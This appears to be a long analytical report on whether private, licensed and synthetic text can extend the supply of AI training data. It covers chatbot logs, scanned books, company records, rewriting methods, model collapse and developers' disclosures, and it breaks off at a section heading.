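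Villalobos and colleagues discounted text from platforms and messaging apps because it raises privacy concerns, is low in quality and is split among competing owners. They added that a model trained on it might reveal people's personal details to other users. A developer can ask users for consent and filter out the worst writing, but it will struggle to persuade a rival to share data that gives the rival an advantage.

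*Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) proposes a way for users to contribute their own records. A patient would log in to her hospital's website through an app, which would pass her medical record to the developer with proof that she had not altered it. If training ran in a sealed computing environment, nobody at the developer would see the record. The hospital would not have to change its systems or even know about the transfer.

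Both researchers helped design similar tools for blockchains, so they have an interest in finding new uses for such tools. Their scheme handles consent, but one person at a time. If a medical record held 10,000 tokens, a developer would need consent from 100 million patients to collect a trillion tokens.

### Is the private web a hundred times larger than the public one?

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common claim that the private web is about 100 times larger than the public one. Epoch's figures do not support this. Epoch estimates that the whole web holds 3,100 trillion tokens, only about six times its estimate of 510 trillion for the indexed web. Even the top of its range for the whole web is only 40 times the bottom of its range for the indexed web.

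The whole-web figure apparently leaves out e-mail, since e-mail's 625 trillion tokens a year exceed the 180 to 500 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues assume for all uploads. Adding ten years of e-mail raises the ratio to about 18. A ratio of 100 would require about 51,000 trillion tokens.

The claim goes back at least in part to 2000. Ari Juels, who co-edited the 2026 survey, had already made it with Koushanfar in 2024. One of their two sources is BrightPlanet's *The Deep Web*, a marketing paper by a company that sold search technology. The paper used data from March 2000 to estimate that the "deep web" was 400 to 550 times the size of the ordinary web.

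BrightPlanet used "deep web" to mean databases, such as patent registers, whose pages appear only when someone runs a search. It classed about 95% of this material as publicly accessible. It left out e-mail and companies' internal networks, which make up much of what people now call private data.

Most of the material was not text either. More than three quarters of the data on the 60 largest sites was in two archives of climate and satellite data, run by the American agencies NOAA and NASA. Lewandowski and Mayr, in *Exploring the Academic Invisible Web*, consider the estimate far too high because BrightPlanet multiplied the number of sites by the mean size of a site, 5.43 million documents, when the median was only 4,950. The mean is the right statistic for estimating a total, but BrightPlanet measured only 100 sites, and when sizes are so uneven, a few very large sites in the sample determine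 the result.

BrightPlanet's ratio would be out of date even if it had been correct in 2000. It compared 7,500 terabytes in the deep web with 19 terabytes in the ordinary web. The plain text of today's indexed web is about 1,750 terabytes, so the whole deep web of 2000, including satellite images, would be only about four times as large.

### Conversations with chatbots

In early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, three times the size of Llama 3's training set. But because models wrote those words, they contain little human knowledge that the developer did not already have. New human text has to come from what users enter.

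*How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports that users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 940 billion a year. The study does not give their length in tokens. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from 2023, the average prompt has about 70 tokens and the average answer about 215. At those lengths, ChatGPT's users would write about 66 trillion tokens a year and the model about 200 trillion.

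The result depends heavily on the assumed prompt length. Prompts in WildChat, another public collection, average almost 300 tokens, and using that figure would raise the users' share to about 280 trillion tokens a year. A few very long prompts increase that average, presumably because some people paste in documents and code.

Pasted text is often already on the web, and millions of people ask similar questions. If half of the 66 trillion tokens are pasted or repetitive, a quarter of the rest come from users who have opted out of training, and a fifth of what remains passes Epoch's quality cut for web text, OpenAI would gain about 5 trillion tokens a year. With WildChat's average, the gain would be about 21 trillion. The shares for pasted text and opt-outs are guesses, so these estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

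The study covered consumer accounts, so this calculation needs no further reduction for business customers. Business contracts normally forbid training unless the customer agrees, which keeps much of the most skilled work people do with chatbots out of training data.

Conversations may be more useful per token than other text, because users show a developer what its model gets wrong. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, said it had trained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted or rejected suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Villalobos and colleagues think models will probably have to learn from users' messages or from acting in the world to know more about the world than people do.

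### What users have agreed to

Companies differ in what they may train on and how easily users can refuse. The table gives the main terms for adults at the end of 2025.

| Company | What it may train on | How a user can refuse | What it normally excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions on the Free, Pro and Max plans, if the user leaves the training setting on | Turn off the setting | Business plans and access through the programming interface |
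| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" or use a temporary chat | Business, Enterprise and Edu plans and the programming interface |
| Google | Gemini app chats and a sample of uploaded files, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Turn off the setting or use a temporary chat | Content in Google Workspace, its office software for organisations |
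| Meta | Adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram, and conversations with Meta AI | File an objection in the EU or UK; no general opt-out in the United States | Private messages, unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta AI |

By changing its terms, a company can gain permission to train on more of its users' data within weeks, whereas collecting the same amount of new text would take years. Until autumn 2025, for example, Anthropic generally did not train on consumer chats without specific permission. It then asked every user to choose whether to allow it, with the switch already set to "on", and extended the storage period from 30 days to five years for those who agreed.

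DePue expects consumer products to become a very large source of data, and suggests that developers persuade important companies to stop deleting their records before anyone has agreed to buy them. A reader who commented on his essay doubts that companies will cooperate, and expects most large ones to insist that developers keep none of their data, because the companies' private knowledge gives them an advantage in negotiations. The consumer terms are therefore a poor guide to whether developers can use the business records that DePue most wants.

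### Bought and scanned books

The court case *Bartz v. Anthropic* produced an unusually detailed account of how a developer turned printed books into training data. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that this was fair use, which American copyright law allows without the owner's permission. He ruled the same way on training models on the books, but not on the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work, to settle claims over about 480,000 of the pirated works. The ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeal court reviewed it because the case was settled.

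An 80,000-word book contains about 100,000 tokens, so a million books yield about 0.1 trillion tokens. Even the roughly 130 million titles Google counted worldwide in 2010 would come to about 13 trillion, slightly less than Llama 3's training set. Scanning every book would therefore yield less text than the web, though the average book is much better written than the average web page.

There is some direct evidence that this kind of text helps. Researchers in Norway, including staff of its National Library, trained models with and without copyrighted Norwegian material. Books and newspapers improved results on Norwegian tests overall, although fiction may have made them worse. The benefit in English is probably smaller, because developers already have much more English text.

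### Licences for news and forums

A licence gives a developer permission to use text it may already have. OpenAI's May 2024 agreement with News Corp, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for a licence.

These sums buy modest amounts of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all of Reddit contains about 600 billion tokens. A newspaper that printed 200 articles of 600 words every day for a century would have an archive of about 5.5 billion tokens. A hundred such archives would contain roughly half a trillion tokens.

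Much of this material also adds nothing to Epoch's estimate, because the indexed web already includes Reddit and any news article that Google can find. The developer gains legal security, a clean copy and new posts as they appear. Paywalled articles and undigitised archives are exceptions, since crawlers may never have collected them.

### Records of failed companies

Company records cost far more per token than books. At the average lengths used above, the Spirit Airlines e-mails and Teams messages that Google bought for $10 million come to about 10 billion tokens. If buying and scanning a book cost $10, the same amount would buy 100 billion tokens of books. Google presumably wanted a record of how employees dealt with delays and faults, which few books contain.

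Smaller companies sell their records too. Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, arranged nearly 100 sales of messages, documents and code in a year. Each sale brought in $10,000 to $100,000, so the total was less than the $10 million price of Spirit's records. Developers use the material to build RL environments.

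SimpleClosure says it removes personal information before a sale. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, still considers the privacy problems substantial, because workplace messages concern identifiable people. Removing names may not be enough in a firm of ten people, where a job title can identify someone.

Training on customers' records raises a further problem, because customers gave their details to one company for one purpose. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, has discussed buying such records from failed start-ups to train its Grok models. Constantin points out that in Europe a failed company cannot sell data it never had a right to.

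### Did SpaceX buy Cursor for its data?

A developer can also get data by buying a company that is still in business. DePue suggests that AI developers use their high valuations to buy datasets "or companies altogether". SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, reported in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*), might be an example. Programmers write code in Cursor's software, so it can record which suggestions they keep and what they change.

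The companies gave other reasons for the deal. In April, SpaceX said it would combine Cursor's product and reach among expert software engineers with the Colossus supercomputer, according to Liberal.gr's *SpaceX*. Cursor (2026) named access to computing power as the main gain when it announced the completed purchase, and did not mention data. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets 60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that SpaceX also needed people, because xAI had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff.

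Data alone would hardly justify the $60 billion price, which is more than eight times what DePue estimates all developers pay outside data vendors in a year. SpaceX bought the whole business, which had annualised revenue of $3 billion by the end of April. Cursor's privacy mode, which keeps customers' code out of training, further limits what SpaceX can use.

A company has good reason not to publicize an interest in its customers' data. Cursor's autocomplete training results show that the data had value, and SpaceX's interest in start-up records shows that it was looking for more. According to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, Cursor engineers found a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX introduced its Grok Bot assistant in August. The investigation suggests that staff did not see a transfer of confidential data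 to SpaceX as part of the plan. Data was probably one attraction of the deal, but the public evidence does not show that it was a main one.

### Held, permitted and shown to help

Lack of permission rules out far more private data than low quality does. Developers can use almost none of the largest holdings, which are messages and e-mail. Books and licensed archives are easy to use but small. Meta might get up to 20 trillion usable tokens from its platforms if it could train on every post, and OpenAI perhaps 5 trillion a year from its users. The indexed web has roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens, so even Meta's 20 trillion would push back Epoch's forecast date for running out of data by only about two and a half months.

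The table gives orders of magnitude in trillions of tokens. "Not shown" means there is no well-known public test, though companies may have run their own.

| Holding | Held | Permitted for training | Shown to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on closed platforms | About 100 at Meta; perhaps 1,000 in all | Tens at most, for each owner's public posts | Not shown |
| Private messages | More than 1,000 sent, mostly unreadable to the operator | Close to zero | Not shown |
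| E-mail | About 600 a year | Close to zero | Not shown |
| ChatGPT users' messages | About 70 a year | About 50 a year, of which perhaps 5 are new and good enough | Not shown as text; user feedback improved Cursor's autocomplete |
| Books | About 10 in existence | 0.1 for every million bought, if other US courts follow *Bartz* | Yes, in Norwegian, except perhaps fiction |
| Licensed news and forums | About 1 | About 1, much of it already counted as public text | Yes for newspapers, in Norwegian |
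| Records of failed companies | About 0.01 for Spirit Airlines | 0.01 or less after personal details are removed | Not shown |

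## Whether data generated in-house can replace human text

A developer that may not train on its users' e-mails can still have its own models write new text without permission. How far that text can replace human writing depends on where its information comes from. A model's paraphrase of a web page it was trained on adds no new facts about the world, but training on the paraphrase may teach the model a fact it missed the first time. A model may also learn a skill from a better model's text, or learn which of its own answers are right when a program checks them.

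There are four main methods. Suppose a local-history page says that a town's bridge opened in 1932 after nine years of work.

| Method | What the developer does | Where new information can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Trains on the page several times | The page, since later passes teach what earlier ones missed |
| Rewriting | Has a model turn the page into a question: when did work on the bridge begin? (1923) | The page, plus anything the rewriting model adds |
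| Generating | Asks a model for a new article about bridges of that period | The generating model's own training, whether true or false |
| Generating and checking | Has a model solve many problems about the load on a bridge and keeps the answers that a program confirms | The checking program |

### Repeating human text

Epoch's allowance for repeated text comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, on limited amounts of web text repeated up to 1,500 times. One 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion fresh tokens.

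They summarised the results in a law of diminishing returns:

*D′* = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. *D′* is the amount of fresh text that would have been as useful. *R*\* is a constant, estimated at about 15. The formula gives the following values.

| Passes over the text | Worth, as a multiple of the unique text |
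|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

The formula overestimates the benefit of many passes because it assumes that extra passes never do harm. In practice, a model eventually starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this and acknowledged that their formula does not cover it.

A newer study gives a lower ceiling. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on both repeated and fresh text, so they could measure directly how much fresh text a repeat replaced. A token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one on the second pass. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after *R*c passes:

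*R*c ≈ 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24

Here *D*/*N* is the number of training tokens per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20, the formula gives about 5.5 passes. The 4.5 repeats are then worth 2.25 passes over new text, so the whole run is worth about 3.3 times the unique text. Chai and Xiong estimate that with a fixed amount of text, loss stops improving at roughly this point, however much computing power the developer adds. That supports the factor of three in Epoch's central estimate of the effective stock. Epoch's maximum factor of five looks realistic only for heavily overtrained models.

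Larger models also tolerate less repetition of the same text. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The public web grows slowly enough to be nearly fixed, so developers that keep enlarging their models may gain less from repeating it than Epoch assumed.

Better training methods can get more out of the same text, but they need more computing power. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, used only 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computing power. They used two methods to get past the point where repeating the text does harm. They increased weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small to discourage memorising, to 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, five models with 1.4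 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The study's better-known figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to an infinite number of infinitely large models.

The five models have 7 billion parameters in total, and the study's settings imply about 16 passes over the text. This takes roughly 10,000 times as much computation as a single compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a developer would need almost six years to achieve such an increase. Running several models at once would also increase the computation needed for every answer. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this increase by having eight small models write text together, then training one new model of the same size on that text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the improvement.

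In a test on mathematics text, eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% when combined, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The comparison overstates how much less data is needed, because the larger run used standard settings. Better settings and repetition alone had added about five percentage points on the smaller set.

Diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a passage rather than always predicting the next one, may also get more out of repeated text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that they did better than ordinary language models when text was scarce.

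### Rewriting it

Rewriting presents the same facts in different words, so a model cannot do well just by memorising a sentence. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages. They rewarded it for well-written text that kept the original page's meaning and structure and was at most 25% longer.

The experiment started with 72 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text, of which a strict quality filter kept a tenth. One model trained on that tenth four times. Another trained twice on a mixture of the same tenth and an equal amount of rewritten text, so both trained on 28.8 billion tokens in total. Adding the rewritten text raised the average score on 22 tests by 14.5% for a model with 400 million parameters and by 4.1% for one with 1.4 billion. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, which used twice as much text, gained 3.7%.

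Much of this gain probably came from pages that the filter would have thrown away. The rewriter worked on all 72 billion tokens, and a filter then selected the best of its output. When Yu and Xiong instead doubled the amount of unedited text from the same pool, the small model's score stayed about the same and the 1.4-billion-parameter model's fell. This kind of rewriting raises the share of web text that developers can use, which Epoch's forecast put at 10% to 40%.

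A developer that has already used every good page has no discarded text to recover. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) imitates that situation by giving each model only a tenth of the human text it needs at the Chinchilla ratio. Its method, SynPro, uses a rewriter model to rephrase each document and convert it into other forms, such as a question with an answer. Whenever the model in training stops improving, SynPro retrains the rewriter to concentrate on what that model has not yet learned.

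The table gives average accuracy on nine tests. The last column shows how many times more fresh text SynPro was worth than plain repetition.

| Model | Human text | Repeating it | SynPro | Fresh text instead | SynPro compared with repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 5.2 times |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 3.7 times |
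| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% | 3.4 times |

At the two larger sizes, SynPro did slightly better than the same number of fresh human tokens. This is somewhat suspicious, since a rewritten page cannot give a model more information about the world than a new page can. A possible explanation is that SynPro turns articles into questions and answers, so its models had already trained on the format of many of the tests. Consistent with this, at the largest size SynPro was well ahead on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions (47.3% against 41.7%), but behind on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (53.9% against 56.5%). Yu and Xiong report that the gains extend to held-out text, so familiarity with the format is unlikely to explain all of them.

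Both methods also rely on models trained on much more text than the experiments allowed. SynPro's rewriter started as OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on trillions of tokens, and the model that checked whether its question-and-answer versions were faithful was trained on 10,000 labels from Google's Gemini. The faithfulness reward is meant to keep this outside knowledge out. After reinforcement learning, the rewriter produced faithful question-and-answer text 96% of the time, up from 35%. For the smallest model, SynPro closed 79% of the gap between repeated and fresh text with reinforcement learning and 39% without it.

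If the factor of 3.4 held for frontier models, it would raise Epoch's effective stock from 300 trillion to about 1,000 trillion tokens. At the usual growth of 2.4 times a year, that would postpone the crossing by about 17 months.

### Generating text with a stronger model

*RePro* and SynPro still rely on human text, either for half or more of the facts their models see in original form or by returning to it repeatedly. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, describes models trained almost entirely on generated text. Its corpus, SYNTH, holds nearly 80 billion tokens of exercises based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The passages selected from those articles contain about 80 million tokens, so each source token yielded roughly a thousand tokens of exercises.

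PleIAs uses one helper model to write questions about a passage and another to write answers with step-by-step reasoning. Both were trained on the output of a much larger frontier model. In a fifth of the exercises, the right response is to refuse, correct the question or express doubt. PleIAs added these because a model trained only on answerable questions learns to answer everything.

To find out how much the data contributed, PleIAs trained three models of the same design, each with about 600 million parameters, on SYNTH, the English Wikipedia repeated about 17 times, and educational PDFs, respectively. The two trained on human text could not answer multiple-choice questions in a valid format until PleIAs gave them some post-training. Even then, the SYNTH model led by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open questions.

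The Wikipedia comparison is the most informative, because it shows that the model learned something from the exercises that it did not learn from 17 passes through the encyclopaedia. The facts in SYNTH came from Wikipedia, but the ways of reasoning and answering came largely from the frontier model. A small company can acquire skills cheaply this way, but a frontier developer has no stronger model to learn from unless it copies a competitor's. It would have to get the extra skill from longer computation or from a checker.

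The source articles also limit the models' factual knowledge. When PleIAs asked its largest model about subjects covered in the corpus, the model declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of its verifiable claims were correct. On subjects outside the corpus, it declined 67% of the time, and only 62% of its verifiable claims were correct. OLMoE, a comparable model trained on web data, declined 7% of the time on the same outside subjects, and 81% of its verifiable claims were correct. Generated exercises can thus replace a lot of web text for teaching a model how to answer, but PleIAs would need more human-written source text to cover more subjects.

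### Generating answers and checking them

Suppose a developer asks a model for two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633, and the model finds 89 and 97 in one of 50 attempts. A program can check each attempt with a single multiplication and discard the 49 failures. Picking the one right answer out of 50 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information. The checker supplies that information, which the model lacked because it could not distinguish its correct attempt from the others. The model can therefore learn from its own output here without any new human text.

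A proof assistant checks each step of a mathematical proof against the rules of logic, and a test suite checks whether a program behaves as intended. The tests still contain some human knowledge, because somebody had to decide what the program should do. But a short test can check a long program, so the model can write most of the training text.

Checkable data can still be narrow, because checking that an answer is right does not show whether the question is useful. For the arithmetic part of SYNTH, PleIAs took about 3,000 problem templates, changed the numbers and recomputed the solutions. This method can produce any number of correct exercises, but the thousandth version of a problem about train times adds little to the first hundred.

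Programs can check arithmetic, but they can't reliably check most writing. Suppose one in ten of a model's business plans is sound. If a judge accepts every sound plan and 2% of the bad ones, 85% of the accepted plans are sound. If the judge accepts 30% of the bad ones, only 27% are sound, and the next model trains mostly on bad plans. A program checking arithmetic can easily accept fewer than 2% of wrong answers. The only reliable test of a business plan is to carry it out, which takes years, and the result depends partly on luck. A developer can have another model grade the plans, but that model may miss the same mistakes as the one that wrote them.

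### Model collapse

Training on unchecked output can also make models forget. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed how this happens and became the standard reference on the subject. It defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

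The effect occurs even if the model learns perfectly. For example, a model could learn from an archive of 1,000 recipes exactly how common each ingredient is, then write 1,000 new recipes. An ingredient found in only one of the original recipes would have a 37% chance of appearing in none of the new ones. If the developer deleted the originals and trained the next model on the new recipes, no later model could bring a missing ingredient back.

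| Original recipes with the ingredient | Chance that it is gone after one generation | Chance that it is gone after ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% |
| 50 | Practically zero | Less than 0.1% |

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) likewise finds that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. Knowledge of an unusual disease or a minor dialect could therefore be lost within a few generations of training, while common knowledge would last much longer.

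Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on the previous generation's output. The ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

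Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not normally delete their old data. In the recipe example, a developer that keeps the original archive cannot lose the rare ingredient, although its share may shrink. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the models got steadily worse. When the output was added to the earlier data, the loss stayed the same or fell.

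The second group had more training data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also let the purely generated datasets grow to the same size. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that the original text mattered and not just the amount of data.

They also proved the point for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If generated data replaces the old, the error after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first model. If the data accumulates, the error is at most:

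1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times that of the first model, however many generations follow. After ten generations, the error is ten times as large in one case and at most about one and a half times in the other.

The original data in the language experiment were children's stories themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories use simple language and contain few rare cases to lose. In a parallel experiment with photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline without stopping it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated pictures.

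Other researchers are more pessimistic. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that even 1% of synthetic data in a training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulating too much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. In the simple statistical model of *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), training on synthetic data alone always ends in collapse, and mixing in real data prevents this only if the developer limits the synthetic part.

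The dispute is partly about what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, a 2025 paper, counts eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error keeps growing from one generation of models to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data still helps once some of it is synthetic. The error could stop growing and still be higher than it would have been with real data.

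However, a developer that has run out of human text would otherwise have to repeat what it has, and SynPro and the models of Kim and colleagues both did better than repetition. Both methods kept the human text in the training mixture and constrained or tested the synthetic text they added, whereas most collapse experiments train on whatever the previous model wrote. SynPro also worked better when it kept its earlier synthetic text instead of using only the latest batch.

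Theory partly supports this practice. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can avoid collapse even when it trains only on generated text, if that text comes from a stable source. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that developers must keep a high enough proportion of real data. Old human writing therefore stays valuable even when models can produce far more text than people do, which may be one reason Anthropic has been buying books printed before 2022.

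### What developers of open-weight models disclose

Some companies that release their models for download have published how much of the training data was generated by other models. The figures are not quite comparable, because some companies count rewritten web pages as synthetic and others list them separately.

Microsoft's report on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, is the most detailed of these reports. Synthetic text made up 40% of the model's training tokens, and rewritten web pages made up another 15%. Microsoft had only about 290 billion distinct synthetic tokens and used them nearly 14 times, so generated text was also in short supply. Alibaba reported in 2025 that Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and that earlier Qwen models had generated "trillions" of them. Arcee AI, an American start-up, said in 2026 that its Trinity Large model had a 17-trillion-token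 training set, for which its data supplier had generated more than 8 trillion tokens.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did not give a share for its Kimi K2 model in 2025 but published a small test of rewriting. A model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions of a text answered 28.9% of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for a model trained ten times on the original. *It's All Training* also names MiniMax and NVIDIA among the developers that use rewriting in recent models.

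These disclosures matter for Epoch's forecast because its demand curve measures the total size of training sets, including text written by models. If models wrote 8 trillion of Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens, at most 9 trillion came directly from people. A developer that generates half its training text needs only as much human text as its full training sets contained about nine and a half months earlier. The growth of training sets since 2024 may therefore overstate how quickly developers are using up the web.

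### What this implies about closed developers

Nobody has published a controlled comparison at frontier scale between a large model trained on rewritten text and an otherwise identical one trained without it. SynPro's largest experiment used 4 billion tokens of human text, less than a three-thousandth of Llama 3's training set. SynPro's advantage over repetition shrank from 5.2 to 3.4 times as the models grew, and *RePro*'s percentage gains shrank too. Three model sizes are too few to tell whether the gains would settle at a useful level or keep shrinking towards zero. Phi-4, Qwen3 and Trinity Large show that developers consider generated text worth using on a large scale, but not how much worse the models would be without it.

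The compute needed to rewrite text is unlikely to have stopped closed developers from trying it. *It's All Training* cites a study in which using a model with more than about 3 billion parameters to do the rewriting brought little further benefit. Reading and rewriting a token with a model of that size takes about 12 billion operations. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on the token takes 2,400 billion, so rewriting adds about half a percent to the compute. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have very likely all at least tested a method that needs so little extra compute and that many of their competitors use.

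Frontier developers' results could be better or worse than the published ones. They have stronger models to generate text with and more programs to check it. But they may already extract more from each page than academic researchers do, in which case rewriting would add less. They also build the most capable models, so they would gain the least from using anyone else's.

If a closed developer disclosed that a large share of its training data was synthetic, that would not prove it had run out of human text. Microsoft used only about 1.3 trillion distinct tokens of ordinary web text for Phi-4, several months after Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Plenty of human text was still available, but Microsoft generated synthetic text because it expected carefully designed exercises to teach a small model more than human text would.

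## What outsiders can establish about closed training sets

Microsoft published a detailed recipe for Phi-4, but the developers of the most capable models don't publish theirs. Outsiders have to rely on short official descriptions, or on inferences from the computing power used to train a model, its vocabulary and the text it produces. They can learn a fair amount this way about how large a training set might be and what kinds of text it contains, but not how much of it is private.

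### System cards and the transparency index

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with each major model, which mostly covers the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, from June 2026, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro lists much the same sources, plus material from Google's workforce. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 descriptions as very brief and little different from those for earlier models.

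The cards confirm that all three companies use private data, but a reader can't tell from them whether it made up 1% or 60% of the mix, how many tokens the mix contained, or how often the developer repeated them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, 20 of which concern data. A company gets credit, for example, for publishing the size of its training set and for naming its five largest sources of licensed, expert-written or synthetic data. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies with an average total score of 36, while IBM scored 95 and xAI 14.

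The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the test, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many questions and added companies. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, and in 2025 it withheld that information.

### The European Union's size bands

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training, but developers do not have to give the exact mix of sources. For the amount of text, they tick one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion,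 or more than 10 trillion.

These bands are nearly useless for checking Epoch's forecast. The top one starts at about the size of the largest training sets of 2024, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens falls in the same band as one trained on 300 trillion. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an online database of the summaries, lists both Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in the top band. Developers also tick one box for all their text, so the summary doesn't show what share is private. They may also leave out datasets that keep changing, which could plausibly include user conversations.

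The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets. Open Future had proposed precise figures for size and composition, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it regrets that the Commission settled for broad ranges.

The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

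| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | Not applicable |
| Large public text dataset named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Licensed archives | Partnerships that may include non-public archives | Yes |
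| Other private datasets | Yes, unnamed | Yes, unnamed |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions, if users allow it, and feedback |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and from other internal and third-party models | From language, vision and speech-to-text models, some of them unreleased |
| Anything else | Tasks by vendors and experienced professionals | "Acquired physical texts" |

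The crawling period OpenAI lists begins almost three years before the company existed, so somebody else must have collected the earliest pages. This supports the idea that old copies of the web remain useful to developers after site owners block crawlers. OpenAI also officially acknowledges that training data is "comparatively scarce" for some fields, languages and tasks, and it uses specialised models to generate data for them, but it does not acknowledge a general shortage of text.

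The line between human and synthetic data is unclear. Anthropic lists speech-to-text models as a source of synthetic data, so a transcript of two people talking may count as synthetic. Even if Anthropic published the synthetic share of its data, outsiders would need to know how much of it was transcribed human speech to interpret the figure.

### Who has published a summary

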